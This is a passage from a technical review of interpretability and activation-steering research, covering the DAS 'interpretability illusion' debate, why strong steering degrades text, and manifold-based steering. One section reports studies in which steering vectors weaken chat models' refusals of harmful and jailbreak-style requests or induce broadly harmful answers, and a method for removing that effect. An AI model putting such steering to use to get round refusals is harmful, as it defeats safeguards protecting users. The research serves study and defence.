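Makelov and colleagues then looked for the effect in GPT-2 small, using the task of completing a sentence with the name that appears only once. Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to determine which name the model outputs. The MLP block in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. Makelov's team used DAS to find one direction for this signal in the residual stream after layer 8, and another among the hidden values of the layer-8 MLP block.

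The MLP block's last step multiplies 3,072 hidden values by a matrix to produce 768 outputs, so the matrix's null space, the set of directions it maps to zero, has at least 2,304 dimensions. The researchers could therefore split the MLP direction into a part that affects the block's output and a part that doesn't. The residual stream has no directions that leave all later components unaffected, so as a substitute they used the directions that three important later heads don't respond to.

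The table shows the percentage by which each patch reduced the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect names. At 0% the patch has no effect, and above 100% the incorrect name has the higher logit on average.

| Patch | MLP block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that affects later computation | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the ignored part | 0% | 13.9% |
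| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the effect is almost the same whether or not the patch includes the ignored part. In the MLP block, most of the effect disappears without it, and patching the entire activation makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. If the logits respond roughly linearly, these figures and the lengths of the two parts imply that about 84% of the effect came from differences in the part that the matrix ignores. The test sentences used names, objects, places and templates that were not used in the search, so memorised examples don't explain the result.

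We can expect such directions in general. An MLP block reads from the residual stream, so its hidden values will usually differ whenever the residual stream carries different information. Its final matrix can push the output in almost any direction, given suitable hidden values. An MLP block between two components that pass information therefore probably contains a direction that seems to carry that information, even if the block has nothing to do with the task. Makelov and colleagues confirmed this by replacing the block's weights with random ones, after which DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect.

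The same problem affects attempts to find where a model stores facts. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions in MLP blocks that made the model complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". The effect disappeared when they removed the null-space part, and patching the whole MLP activation had almost no effect. They also showed that such patches are closely related to ROME, a method that changes a fact by slightly editing an MLP block's output weights. This would explain why other researchers found that ROME works even in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. A successful edit shows that changing the layer can produce the new answer, which is weak evidence that the old answer came from that layer.

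### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. The group, which includes developers of DAS, points out that natural activations need not be orthogonal to the null-space of the next matrix. A good direction may therefore have a component in the null-space, and removing that component can weaken the patch without showing that the direction was flawed.

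They illustrate this with the three-value network. Even the direction of h₃, which carries the signal, has a null-space part. Removing it leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching from 5 into 1 with this vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the test would reject the correct direction.

The argument in the abstract is sound, but this example can't decide the dispute. The patching formula assumes a vector of length 1, and (0, 0.4, 0.2) is shorter. If we rescale it to length 1, as Wu and colleagues say the original code does, the patch gives 5, which is the full effect. They state that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but here rescaling removes it. The same calculation for the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 gives 40% of the effect without rescaling and 100% with it. So the test favours the wrong direction without rescaling and treats both directions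 the same with it.

This happens because the network has a single output, which depends on only one direction in the hidden layer. Any patch of the right length along that direction copies the whole output. GPT-2's MLP block has 768 outputs, so the test isn't trivial there. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in their toy network are somewhat arbitrary, since rotating the coordinates can make the misleading direction look like the one that carries the signal.

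The reply is more persuasive about the experiments. The MLP direction in GPT-2 small changed the model's answer in 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual-stream direction. Wu and colleagues got similar results, 4% and 70%, and regard 4% as a failure to find anything. A researcher who required high interchange accuracy would have rejected the MLP direction and kept the residual-stream direction.

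They also criticise the measure based on logit differences. If a patch lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about 50% although the model behaves almost identically. But GPT-2 small's average logit difference on this task is about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 in favour of the correct name. A reduction of 46.7% lowers the odds to about 6.5 to 1. That is a substantial effect for one direction in one component, even if it rarely changes the answer.

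In the experiments on facts, the patches did change the answer, so checking for high accuracy would not have exposed them. Wu and colleagues object that each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Such a direction only has to return the other prompt's answer, and it would probably fail on any new fact. This is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of DAS, which is supposed to find variables that work across many examples. It also supports a narrower version of the original warning, that a patch tuned to a few examples is poor evidence about where a model stores information.

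The conference version (Makelov, Lange et al., 2024), which has the original title, is somewhat closer to this position. It keeps the term "illusion" but adds that the effect seems to be strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. Atticus Geiger, who helped develop DAS and write the reply, is a co-author.

The two groups agree on the algebra and on the direction in the residual stream. Much of their remaining disagreement is about what makes a direction part of a model's mechanism. The patch's reliance on the null-space doesn't matter if the claim is only that changing the direction changes the output. But the evidence from GPT-2 small is against the claim that the unmodified MLP block passes later layers information about which name came first. The best evidence is that patching the entire block slightly strengthens the model's preference for the correct name, and that random weights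 work as well as trained ones. Neither result depends on the disputed step of removing the null-space part.

Another explanation, which is harder to exclude, is that the block contains two signals about the names that normally cancel, as h₁ and h₂ do in the example above. Patching one direction would then separate them, while patching the whole block would move both together and show no effect. Makelov and colleagues think this is unlikely, because almost every MLP block between two communicating components would need to contain such a pair. They concede that no agreed definition of a model's true mechanism exists to settle the matter. They recommend searching for directions in the residual stream, which every update at a token position has to pass through, and checking what a direction does by means other than its effect on the output.

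### Penalising divergence during the search

Moving an activation along a dormant direction takes it somewhere natural inputs don't go. A search that also penalised unnatural activations might therefore be less likely to choose such a direction. Grant and colleagues try this with a counterfactual latent loss. For each patch, they find natural activations that already have the variable values that the patched activation should have. The target h* is the average of these activations, and the loss is

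L = ½‖ĥ − h*‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

where the last term is the cosine similarity between the patched activation and the target. The loss is lowest when the two are identical.

They first added this loss, with an adjustable weight, to the usual objective of Boundless DAS on a 7-billion-parameter language model. When the weight was small, the Earth Mover's Distance fell while interchange accuracy stayed about the same. The original dataset contained few natural activations with the right combination of values, so they had to generate an extra prompt for each patch. Generating these prompts is possible only when the researcher can write one that gives every variable its intended value.

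A second experiment used artificial activations with known structure. Ten classes lay on a two-by-five grid defined by two features, and each activation also had 16 dimensions of random noise. (The exact amount of noise in the two features is unclear, because the printed covariance matrix is invalid, with variances of 0.01 and a covariance of 0.2.) Grant and colleagues trained a small network to identify the class, then searched for the two features with either the usual DAS objective or a modified counterfactual loss that applied only to the directions under study.

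| Training objective | Earth Mover's Distance | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Usual DAS objective | 0.032 | 99.7% |
| Modified counterfactual loss | 0.007 | 99.88% |

The distance fell by more than three-quarters, but accuracy was near 100% in both cases, so this comparison can't show whether the closer directions describe the network any better.

A harder test offers some evidence that they do. Grant and colleagues divided the classes into a tightly spaced group and a widely spaced one, found directions using one group, and tested them on the other. The counterfactual loss gave higher accuracy than the usual objective. Across 30 training runs, the Earth Mover's Distance during training explained 73% of the variation in accuracy on the unseen group. The slope was −0.34, so reducing the distance by 0.025, as in the table, would correspond to a gain of about 0.9 percentage points.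 The runs used three different objectives, so some of the correlation may come from other differences between those objectives.

Using an average as the target is a potential weakness. In the ReLU network above, the average of the two class-A activations is the one point between them that the network assigns to class B. A counterfactual loss with that target would pull patched activations towards a point where the patch fails. The risk is smaller when the natural activations with the same variable values form one compact cluster, as they did in the artificial task.

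Grant and colleagues acknowledge that their modified loss reduces harmless and harmful divergence alike, and that a small remaining divergence can still activate a hidden pathway. They tested it only in simple artificial settings, and they have no general way to decide which divergences are harmful to a given claim. They think any divergence outside the null-space could be harmful, which is an obstacle to completely understanding a network through current interventions. But they think many practical projects can manage without a complete understanding, provided that researchers test their interventions on a large enough set of examples.

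## Why does strong steering degrade text and change unrelated behaviour?

Steering a language model is meant to change one behaviour and leave everything else the same. Stronger steering usually changes that behaviour more, but the text also drifts from the user's request and eventually becomes repetitive or incoherent. Even while the text stays fluent, steering can change behaviour that seems unrelated to the steering vector, such as whether the model refuses harmful requests.

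### Strength and the quality of the text

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, compared steering methods on 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. They used versions of Google's Gemma-2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters and steered each at two different layers. The models answered ordinary instructions at 14 steering strengths, and another language model graded the answers. It gave 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept (c), following the instruction (i) and fluency (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

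S = 3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

which is zero if any of the three grades is zero.

Stronger steering lowered the instruction grade for every method. In later layers the concept grade mostly kept rising with strength, but in earlier layers it rose and then fell, so past a certain strength, steering them harder lowered both grades. A lower instruction grade doesn't always mean the text is damaged, though. Steering toward the Golden Gate Bridge can make a model answer a cooking question with a fluent paragraph about the bridge, which also lowers the grade.

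Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on half of the instructions and measured the score on the other half. Even so, adding the difference between average activations got a mean score of only 0.24, compared with 0.89 for a prompt that asked for the concept. A mean of 0.24 could mean that nearly every answer was poor, or that 80% of answers scored zero and the rest scored 1.2, the score for grades of 2, 1 and 1.

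The right strength also differs between models. Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025), in *Steering off Course*, tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of the methods they tested are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A model given five pairs such as "hot, cold" will usually give the opposite of the next word. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts like this, and adding it to the model's activations should make the model do the task without examples. A task vector is the whole activation from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the activation in a prompt without them.

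The table gives the share of model-task pairs in which each method recovered at least a given fraction of the accuracy with five examples. Most of the 11 tasks were single-word translations.

| Method | Half | Three-quarters | 90% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default strength and heads | 47% | 37% | 20% | 12% |
| Function vector, best settings | 76% | 68% | 52% | 28% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 54% | 35% | 16% |

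Tuning helps a lot, but in about a quarter of combinations no setting of the function vector recovered even half of the accuracy. The tuned figures are probably too high, because Da Silva and colleagues tested many settings on 50 word pairs and kept the best result. They searched eight strengths, eight numbers of heads and every layer, which makes 2,048 settings for a 32-layer model. With 50 pairs, the measured accuracy of a setting whose true accuracy is 50% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the best result will partly reflect luck.

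These experiments measured whether the most probable token was correct, so they are evidence about steering that fails to work, not about fluency. (The third method, DoLa, compares the predictions of early and late layers instead of adding a vector. It brought little or no improvement in most of the ten models tested.)

### The limit of very strong steering

For most current transformers, we can work out what happens as the strength grows without bound. Suppose we add αv to the residual stream h at some position. Each later attention or MLP block reads a normalised copy of the stream and adds its output F to the stream:

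h ← h + F(Norm(h))

Norm(x) = √n · g ⊙ x / ‖x‖

Here n is the number of entries in x, g is a vector of learned scales, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. However long x is, Norm(x) is never longer than √n times the largest scale in g. An attention block computes weighted averages of linear functions of such vectors, and an MLP block applies a continuous function to one of them. The output of each block therefore stays below a limit that doesn't depend on α. If these limits add up to B over all the later blocks, the final state is

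h_final = αv + h + r, with ‖r‖ ≤ B

Normalisation ignores length, so we can divide by α first:

Norm(h_final) = Norm(v + (h + r)/α) → Norm(v)

The model computes its logits from this normalised state, so they approach fixed values that depend on v and not on the prompt. The logits of the ReLU classifiers discussed earlier, by contrast, grow linearly. Every later block also receives nearly the same input, Norm(v), at the steered position, whatever the prompt.

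If we steer every new token this strongly, the model predicts the same distribution at each step. It would repeat one token forever if it always picked the most probable token, or produce random tokens with no grammar if it sampled.

The argument assumes that the model normalises before each block and before the logits, but doesn't normalise the residual stream itself. It also assumes finite weights, exact arithmetic and a nonzero v. For layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean, the entries of v must not all be equal. The result applies only at steered positions. If we steer only the prompt and read the output at a later position, that position still carries information about its own token.

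We can also bound how close the final state is to the limit. The angle θ between h_final and v satisfies

sin θ ≤ ‖h + r‖ / (α‖v‖)

whenever the right-hand side is below 1. If h + r has a length of 100, an added vector of length 1,000 guarantees an angle below 6 degrees, while an added vector of length 100 guarantees nothing. The bound is of little use unless the added vector is many times longer than the activation, so only measurements can tell us what happens at moderate strengths.

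At moderate strengths, normalisation predictably shrinks everything in the activation except the added vector. If v is at right angles to h and the added vector is k times as long as h, the next block receives the original contents of h at 1/√(1 + k²) of their usual size. That is 89% for k = 0.5, 71% for k = 1 and 32% for k = 3. So a vector can weaken every feature of the input without overlapping with any of them. The plateaus in GPT-2 suggest that later layers can tolerate some disturbance of this kind before the output changes much.

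### Telling the explanations apart

At ordinary strengths, at least four different problems could produce bad text or side effects.

| Explanation | How steering would cause the failure | Experiment that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving the manifold | Later layers receive a state unlike those in training | Compare edits with the same length and target effect but different distances from natural activations |
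| Overlap | The vector also changes other features | Remove the shared part and see whether only the side effect disappears |
| Wrong direction | The model doesn't use this direction for the concept | Change the direction but keep the layer and length the same |
| Accumulation | Early mistakes become part of the input for later tokens | Stop steering but keep the steered text, or keep steering but supply normal text |

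A small effect on each token can add up to a large effect on the whole text. If each new token has a 1% chance of sending the text off course for good, about 72% of 128-token answers will go off course.

Wu and colleagues provide evidence that many steering vectors point in the wrong direction. They also tested how well each direction detects its concept in text, measured by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance. The table shows results averaged over both models and the two layers tested in each.

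| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for both detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature matched by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

A linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a concept from an activation, detected concepts as well as any other method but was the worst of these five at steering. An example with two coordinates shows how this can happen. Suppose h = (c + n, n), where c is the strength of the concept and n is irrelevant variation. A probe can recover c exactly by computing h₁ − h₂, so it learns the direction (1, −1). But text with more of the concept changes only h₁, while steering along (1, −1) also lowers h₂. If n is never negative in natural text, lowering h₂ can also take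 the activation off the manifold, so the explanations in the table can be true together.

At any given instruction grade, the direction trained for both purposes had the highest concept grade, so some of the damage from the other methods was avoidable without changing the layer. But training a direction to produce particular text could find a hidden pathway, so good steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction.

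Experiments with task vectors suggest that steering can fail even when the vector itself is natural. They replace an activation with a complete one from a real prompt, yet in 31% of the combinations tested, this recovered less than half of the accuracy the model reaches when given examples, even at the best layer. The replacement may still be unnatural alongside the activations at other positions.

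### Effects on refusals

Steering can make chat models less likely to refuse harmful requests, even if the vector represents something harmless. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which random vectors and SAE features had this effect.

One set of experiments used a vector computed from the difference between a model's activations before and after further training on one narrow kind of unsafe data. Adding this vector to the original model's activations produced harmful answers on many unrelated subjects. The rate of harmful answers rose with steering strength, then fell as the text became incoherent. Part of the fall comes from the measure, which counts only answers that are both harmful and coherent.

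Steering can weaken refusals of harmful requests without visibly damaging the text. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III steered four models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, adding the difference between average activations hardly changed fluency. But on a scale where 1 is safest, the model's safety score fell from 0.97 to 0.93 for plainly harmful requests, and from 0.55 to 0.27 for prompts written to get past refusals.

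In the 7-billion-parameter Qwen, the method that damaged fluency most lowered safety on the adversarial prompts by only 5 points, while the other four lowered it by 12 to 18 points. Garbled answers are probably less likely to be harmful. All of these vectors were meant to reduce some refusals, so the safety measured here is closely related to the behaviour they targeted, not unrelated to it.

In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested overlap as an explanation, using vectors for traits such as openness and sycophancy. In six models, steering with them raised the rate of harmful answers by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait and the model. They also estimated a refusal direction for each model by subtracting its average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones.

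In five of the six models, the cosine similarity between a vector and the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the variation in the vectors' effects, but in the smallest model it explained only 2%. The true relationship may be weaker, because these figures come from the test condition with the clearest effect and, judging from the published statistics, from only about nine vectors per model.

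Li and colleagues then removed the overlap from each vector:

v⊥ = v − (v·r)r

where r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. If this overlap caused all of the change in refusals, v⊥ should have almost no effect on them. In the five larger models, the average effect shrank by only about 15 to 25%.

A vector's overlap with r can predict its effect on refusals well even if that overlap causes little of the effect. Suppose the effect is 0.2a + 0.8b, where a is the vector's overlap with r and b is its overlap with other directions that matter for refusals. If a equals b for every vector, a predicts the effect perfectly, but removing the overlap with r removes only 20% of the effect. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and that later layers may also rebuild the part that was removed.

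General damage from leaving the manifold could explain some of the remaining effect. It is also a more natural explanation for the effect of random vectors, since a random direction in 4,096 dimensions typically has a cosine similarity of only about 0.016 with r. But it doesn't explain why some trait vectors increase refusals and others reduce them, or why these differences follow the overlap with r so closely. Overlap with a group of refusal-related directions fits the evidence for trait vectors better.

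A method called CAST supports this view. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, train it to find a direction b of length 1 to remove from the steering vector, instead of assuming that the standard refusal direction is the right one. CAST minimises

L_safety + λ₁(L_effect − ε₁) + λ₂(L_false − ε₂)

The first term penalises any drop in refusals of harmful requests. L_effect measures how far the output on prompts about the target behaviour differs from what the original vector produces, and L_false measures new refusals of harmless requests. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ increase whenever L_effect and L_false exceed their limits, ε₁ and ε₂.

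The next table gives the rate of harmful answers, averaged over three target behaviours and seven kinds of test.

| | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The edited vectors kept between 88% and 113% of the original effect on the target behaviour, depending on the model. They probably still move activations about as far as the original vectors do, so general damage is unlikely to be the main cause of the lost refusals in these models. Without the constraints, however, the search for one Llama vector increased refusals of harmless requests by about 50 percentage points.

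Li and Kasneci conclude that the harmful part of a steering vector can be separated from the useful part. Their results support this less strongly than they support the method's usefulness. Removing only the harmful part should return the rate to its level without steering, but in both Qwen models the rate fell below that level. CAST may therefore have added a push towards refusal. However, a simple push would reverse when the steering strength changed sign, and in Qwen 7B the rate fell with both positive and negative strengths in most kinds of test, so neither explanation fully accounts for the results.

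The effects of steering may also accumulate as the model generates text. Xiong, He and colleagues argue in *Steering Externalities* (2026) that benign steering makes a refusal less likely in the first few tokens, and that the model then continues in line with them.

### Models that return to the topic

The text a model has already written can also help it recover. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.3-70B sometimes interrupts an off-topic answer with a phrase such as "wait, that's not right" and returns to the question, even though the steering continues. They call this endogenous steering resistance.

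They gave five models 38 requests to explain something and steered every generated token with an SAE feature unrelated to the request. Another language model split each response into attempts wherever there was an explicit restart, and scored each attempt out of 100. They chose a strength for each feature at which the first attempt scored about 30 on average. In one example, steering with a feature for body positions turned an explanation of probability into one about standing, sitting and lying. That attempt scored 0. The second scored 75, although it still contained an odd reference to optics.

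With steering, Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. Each of the four smaller models improved on its first attempt in less than 1% of responses. None of the 7,892 responses without steering contained a restart. Restarts were most common slightly below the chosen strength, and stronger steering produced repetition instead. The count misses responses that drift back to the topic without an explicit restart.

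McKenzie and colleagues looked for features that contribute to restarts by comparing normal answers paired with their own requests to the same answers paired with the wrong requests. They selected 26 SAE features whose activity differed between the two sets. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced the share of responses with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 5.5%, a fall of 25%. This difference is nearly four standard errors if we treat the responses as independent. First attempts scored about the same with and without the features zeroed (27.4 and 26.3), so zeroing them didn't simply weaken the steering.

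Two controls suggest that the effect is specific to these features. Zeroing random features with similar activity left the rate of successful corrections about the same, at 4.2% compared with 3.8%. On 20 new requests from other subject areas, zeroing the 26 features cut that rate, initially 5.0%, by 30 to 45%. But in the main experiment, zeroing them left three-quarters of the repeated attempts, so the 26 features are at most part of the mechanism. About half of them were also more active on matched answers than on mismatched ones, so the set is hard to describe as a detector of off-topic text.

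Off-topic text alone can trigger a restart, so the model doesn't need to detect the steering itself. McKenzie and colleagues had an unsteered copy of the model continue the beginnings of steered responses. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model in a matched comparison. About 95% of the unsteered model's corrections succeeded, compared with about 50% under steering. The model could therefore recover from the accumulated off-topic text alone, but continued steering made recovery harder.

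They also asked whether the on-topic text after a restart is enough to keep a steered model on topic. For 447 successful corrections, they used a separate scoring method to compare the relevance of three kinds of steered text.

| Steered text | Average score |
|---|---|
| New response with no earlier text | 8.7 |
| Continuation of normal on-topic text | 30.4 |
| Text after the model's own correction | 54.5 |

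Normal on-topic text accounts for about half of the improvement. The paper suggests that the rest may come from the wording of the correction or from internal mechanisms that resist the steering. Selection probably explains some of the gap too, because the 447 cases were included only if the model's correction had succeeded, while the continuations of normal text weren't selected for success. Generating several new continuations after each correction, and counting the failures, would remove this advantage.

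Prompts can make restarts more common. When the prompt told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed it was off-topic, the share of responses with repeated attempts rose from 7.4% to 31.7%. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on artificial examples of self-correction also produced more restarts, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed the same. The model seems to have learned to produce self-correction phrases without getting better at correcting itself.

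### Can a model report an injected concept?

A more direct test of whether a model can detect steering is to add a concept vector and ask the model if it notices anything unusual. Jack Lindsey reported in *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models* (2025) that models can sometimes detect artificial changes to their activations. According to McKenzie and colleagues, such abilities increase with scale.

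These reports need controls, because steering towards a concept also makes the model more likely to write about it. Suppose a model mentions the ocean and then reports that someone has injected the concept of the ocean. It could have inferred this from its own text, just as the unsteered Llama restarted after reading off-topic text. A report is more informative if it comes before any text that reveals the concept.

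Steering might also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question, which researchers can check by asking questions whose correct answer is no. They can use random vectors of the same length to test whether the model responds to the concept or only to a large disturbance. Naming the concept correctly isn't decisive, since the vector may directly raise the probability of that word. The model also has to report an injection more often when there is one than when there isn't.

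A weak steering vector may have no measurable effect, while a very strong one makes it hard for later layers to extract information from the question. If the model doesn't report a very strong vector, the normalisation limit may be the reason, so the missing report isn't good evidence that the model can't detect a smaller change.

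## Do interventions that stay near natural activations work better?

If steering damages text because it takes activations off the manifold of natural activations, an intervention that keeps activations on the manifold should do less damage. Researchers have tried moving activations along a curve fitted to natural ones, repairing activations after steering them, and limiting how far steering can push them. In most published comparisons, these methods do better than adding a fixed vector. The reason is harder to establish, because each method also changes something else, such as the size of the push or how much the researcher has to know about the concept.

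### Moving along a fitted curve

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition problems about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as which day comes four days after Monday. They took the activations at the last position after layer 28 and fitted a smooth curve s in 64 dimensions through the average activation, or centroid, for each correct answer.

Every point on the curve has a coordinate u, like a position on a dial. Manifold steering changes the coordinate steadily from u₀ to u₁ and looks up the matching activation:

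h(t) = s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

Linear steering mixes the two centroids directly:

h(t) = (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

In both cases, t takes 50 values from 0 to 1. For each value, the researchers put h(t) into 16 prompts and averaged the resulting probabilities.

Manifold steering from Monday to Thursday shifted probability to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. With linear steering, probability tended to jump between answers that aren't neighbours. Near the middle of some linear paths, words outside the task had more probability than any single answer.

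To measure how natural the outputs were, the researchers fitted a second curve through the model's average output distributions. If p is an output and q is the nearest point on this curve, the distance between them is

D = −log Σᵢ √(pᵢqᵢ)

which is zero when the two are identical. The energy of a path is the sum of D over its 50 points.

| Task | Energy, fitted curve | Energy, straight line |
|---|---|---|
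| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The curve's energy is between 2.6 and 3.0 times lower, but the absolute size of the difference varies a lot. For weekdays, the straight line's average distance is 0.93/50, or about 0.02, so most of its outputs are nearly natural. If an output splits evenly between Monday and Thursday while the nearest natural output is all Monday, D is 0.35. Three such points would exceed the whole path's energy. For ages, the average distance is 0.27 for the straight line and 0.10 for the curve, so even the curve produces somewhat unnatural outputs. (The main text of the paper defines energy as an integral, which would make these figures averages. That can't be right for ages, since an average distance of 13.49 would mean almost no overlap with natural outputs.)

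Energy doesn't penalize jumps. A path that stayed at Monday and then switched instantly to Thursday would score zero, because both outputs are natural. Whether a jump is a problem depends on the purpose of the intervention. For someone who only wants to change the answer from Monday to Thursday, either method works, because both end at the same centroid in the 64 dimensions. The curve is useful to someone who wants the values in between.

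The two methods also replace different amounts of the activation. Linear steering overwrites all 4,096 dimensions, including any other information from the prompt, while manifold steering overwrites only the 64 and keeps the rest. Some of the benefit could therefore come from the information that manifold steering keeps. This probably isn't the main cause, because the benefit is similar on tasks where both methods should replace practically the same thing. With only 49 weekday prompts and 48 letter prompts, the activations vary in at most 48 and 47 dimensions, so the 64 dimensions can hold all of that variation. The energy ratios for these two tasks (2.7 and 2.9) are similar to those for months and ages (3.0 and 2.6), which have 84 and 909 prompts.

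It is harder to rule out that the benefit comes from the centroids the curve passes through. When the curve reaches Tuesday, the researchers insert an average Tuesday activation, so it isn't surprising that the model answers Tuesday. Straight segments joining neighbouring days would pass through the same centroids. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the curvature between centroids matters or only the centroids themselves. When the concept is age, 91 centroids determine the curve, so straight segments would probably follow it closely.

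Llama could have learned the order of days and ages in training, so the researchers also tested a structure that exists only in the prompt. They assigned ordinary nouns to the 25 squares of a grid and gave the model a sequence of 2,048 nouns from a random walk across it. They then fitted a two-dimensional surface to the activations, using the true grid positions as coordinates. Moving along one axis of the surface changed the predicted row or column and hardly affected the other. With linear steering, the predictions again jumped between the endpoints.

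### From outputs back to activations

Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, which they call pullback. They picked 20 evenly spaced distributions along the output curve, then used an optimiser to find a path of activations that would make the model produce them. The search started from a straight line and could change 32 of the 64 dimensions. The objective didn't include the fitted activation curve, so a close match between that curve and the path found would suggest that natural outputs and natural activations correspond.

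They measured the match with

R² = 1 − Σ‖h(t) − c(t)‖² / Σ‖h(t) − h̄‖²

where c(t) is the point on the fitted curve nearest to h(t), and h̄ is the average of the path.

| Task | R², optimised path | R², straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.77 | 0.42 |
| Months | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| Letters | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| Ages | 0.47 | 0.24 |

The optimised paths clearly bend towards the curve, though less so for ages. But the researchers projected both paths onto the few directions that hold 99% of the curve's variation before computing R², so a path could leave the manifold at right angles to all of these directions without lowering R².

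The search has room for such departures because it can vary 32 numbers, while a weekday output has only seven free numbers (eight probabilities, for the seven days and "other", that must sum to 1). Many different activations could therefore give the same output for a single prompt. The search had to match the outputs for 16 prompts at once, which narrows the choice but may still leave more than one solution.

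The search procedure suggests that unnatural solutions exist. In the experiments on months, letters and ages, the researchers added a small penalty for activations of unusual length, to keep the search out of a "high-norm shortcut basin". These shortcuts are presumably overlong activations that still produce natural-looking outputs. If so, a natural-looking output is weak evidence that the activation behind it is natural.

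The same paper reports an experiment on a small network that predicts the next frame of a video of a car in a valley. Steering in a straight line between two positions produced frames with a blurred or ambiguous car, followed by a jump, while steering along the fitted curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. In the pullback test, the optimised paths lay an average of 0.29 from the fitted curve, compared with 2.22 for straight lines. The pullback result is less informative for this network because the paths had to match a set of probabilities calculated from the activation's distances to points on the fitted curve, rather than the predicted frame. Matching those probabilities more or less forces the activation back onto the curve.

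### Learning the geometry

To fit a curve, a researcher needs a labelled average for each answer and has to decide whether the answers form a loop or a line. Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026), in *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, try to avoid both requirements. They train an encoder, a network that maps each activation to a short code, so that the distance between two codes matches the difference between the model's two output distributions. A small step δ then has squared length

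δᵀ(JᵀJ + εI)δ

where J is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives and ε is a small constant. A step that changes the output counts as long, and a step that doesn't change it counts as almost nothing. Steering follows the shortest path by this measure. The researcher still has to list the possible answers, but doesn't have to label any prompts.

On the same four tasks, the learned paths ended with the target answer 1.4 to 5.7 times as probable as with the better baseline. Their energy was 12 times lower than the baselines' for weekdays and 2.4 times lower for months, but higher for letters and ages, which have more possible answers.

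This result partly answers the objection that fitted curves work only because the researcher supplies the order of the answers. It supports the manifold explanation less strongly, because the training rewarded the encoder for matching differences between outputs, not for staying close to natural activations. The advantage also appeared only in encoders that read all 4,096 dimensions, not in those that read 64 principal components, so reducing the activations may discard directions that matter to the output. Oozeer and colleagues claim only that a useful low-dimensional approximation can be learned, not that a smooth manifold exists.

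### Repairing a steered activation

The methods so far work only for concepts with a known set of values. Luo and colleagues instead use their diffusion model of activations, which they call a Generative Latent Prior (GLP), to correct an activation after ordinary steering. This works with any steering vector:

1. Add the vector to the activation, then standardise the result with the mean and standard deviation of natural activations. Call this z.
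2. Mix z with random noise ε: x = (1 − t₀)z + t₀ε, with t₀ = 0.5.
3. Lower t from t₀ to 0 over 20 time points, updating x ← x − Δt · û(x, t) at each step, where û is the GLP's estimate of the noise minus the clean activation.
4. Undo the standardisation and let the language model continue.

The noise hides the fine detail of the steered activation, and the GLP fills in detail typical of natural activations. A larger t₀ allows bigger corrections but preserves less of the steered activation. This is also a flow-based method, because the GLP is trained with a form of flow matching.

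A simple case shows what the correction does to a push. Suppose natural activations vary along some direction as a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and the GLP has learned this perfectly. With t₀ = 0.5 and infinitely small steps, a steered value z comes back as

z′ = (z + ε) · σ / √(σ² + 1)

The multiplier is 0.95 when σ is 3, so most of the push remains, but it is only 0.10 when σ is 0.1. The correction therefore removes most of the steering along directions in which natural activations hardly vary, even if the researcher wanted a change there.

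The GLP's correction also doesn't guarantee a natural result. If activations were Gaussian and the GLP were perfect, a value ten standard deviations from the mean would come back at about seven with σ = 1, which is still extremely unusual. Neither assumption holds, so the trained GLP may correct more or less than this. The GLP is itself a neural network, and a strongly steered activation may be unlike anything in its training data.

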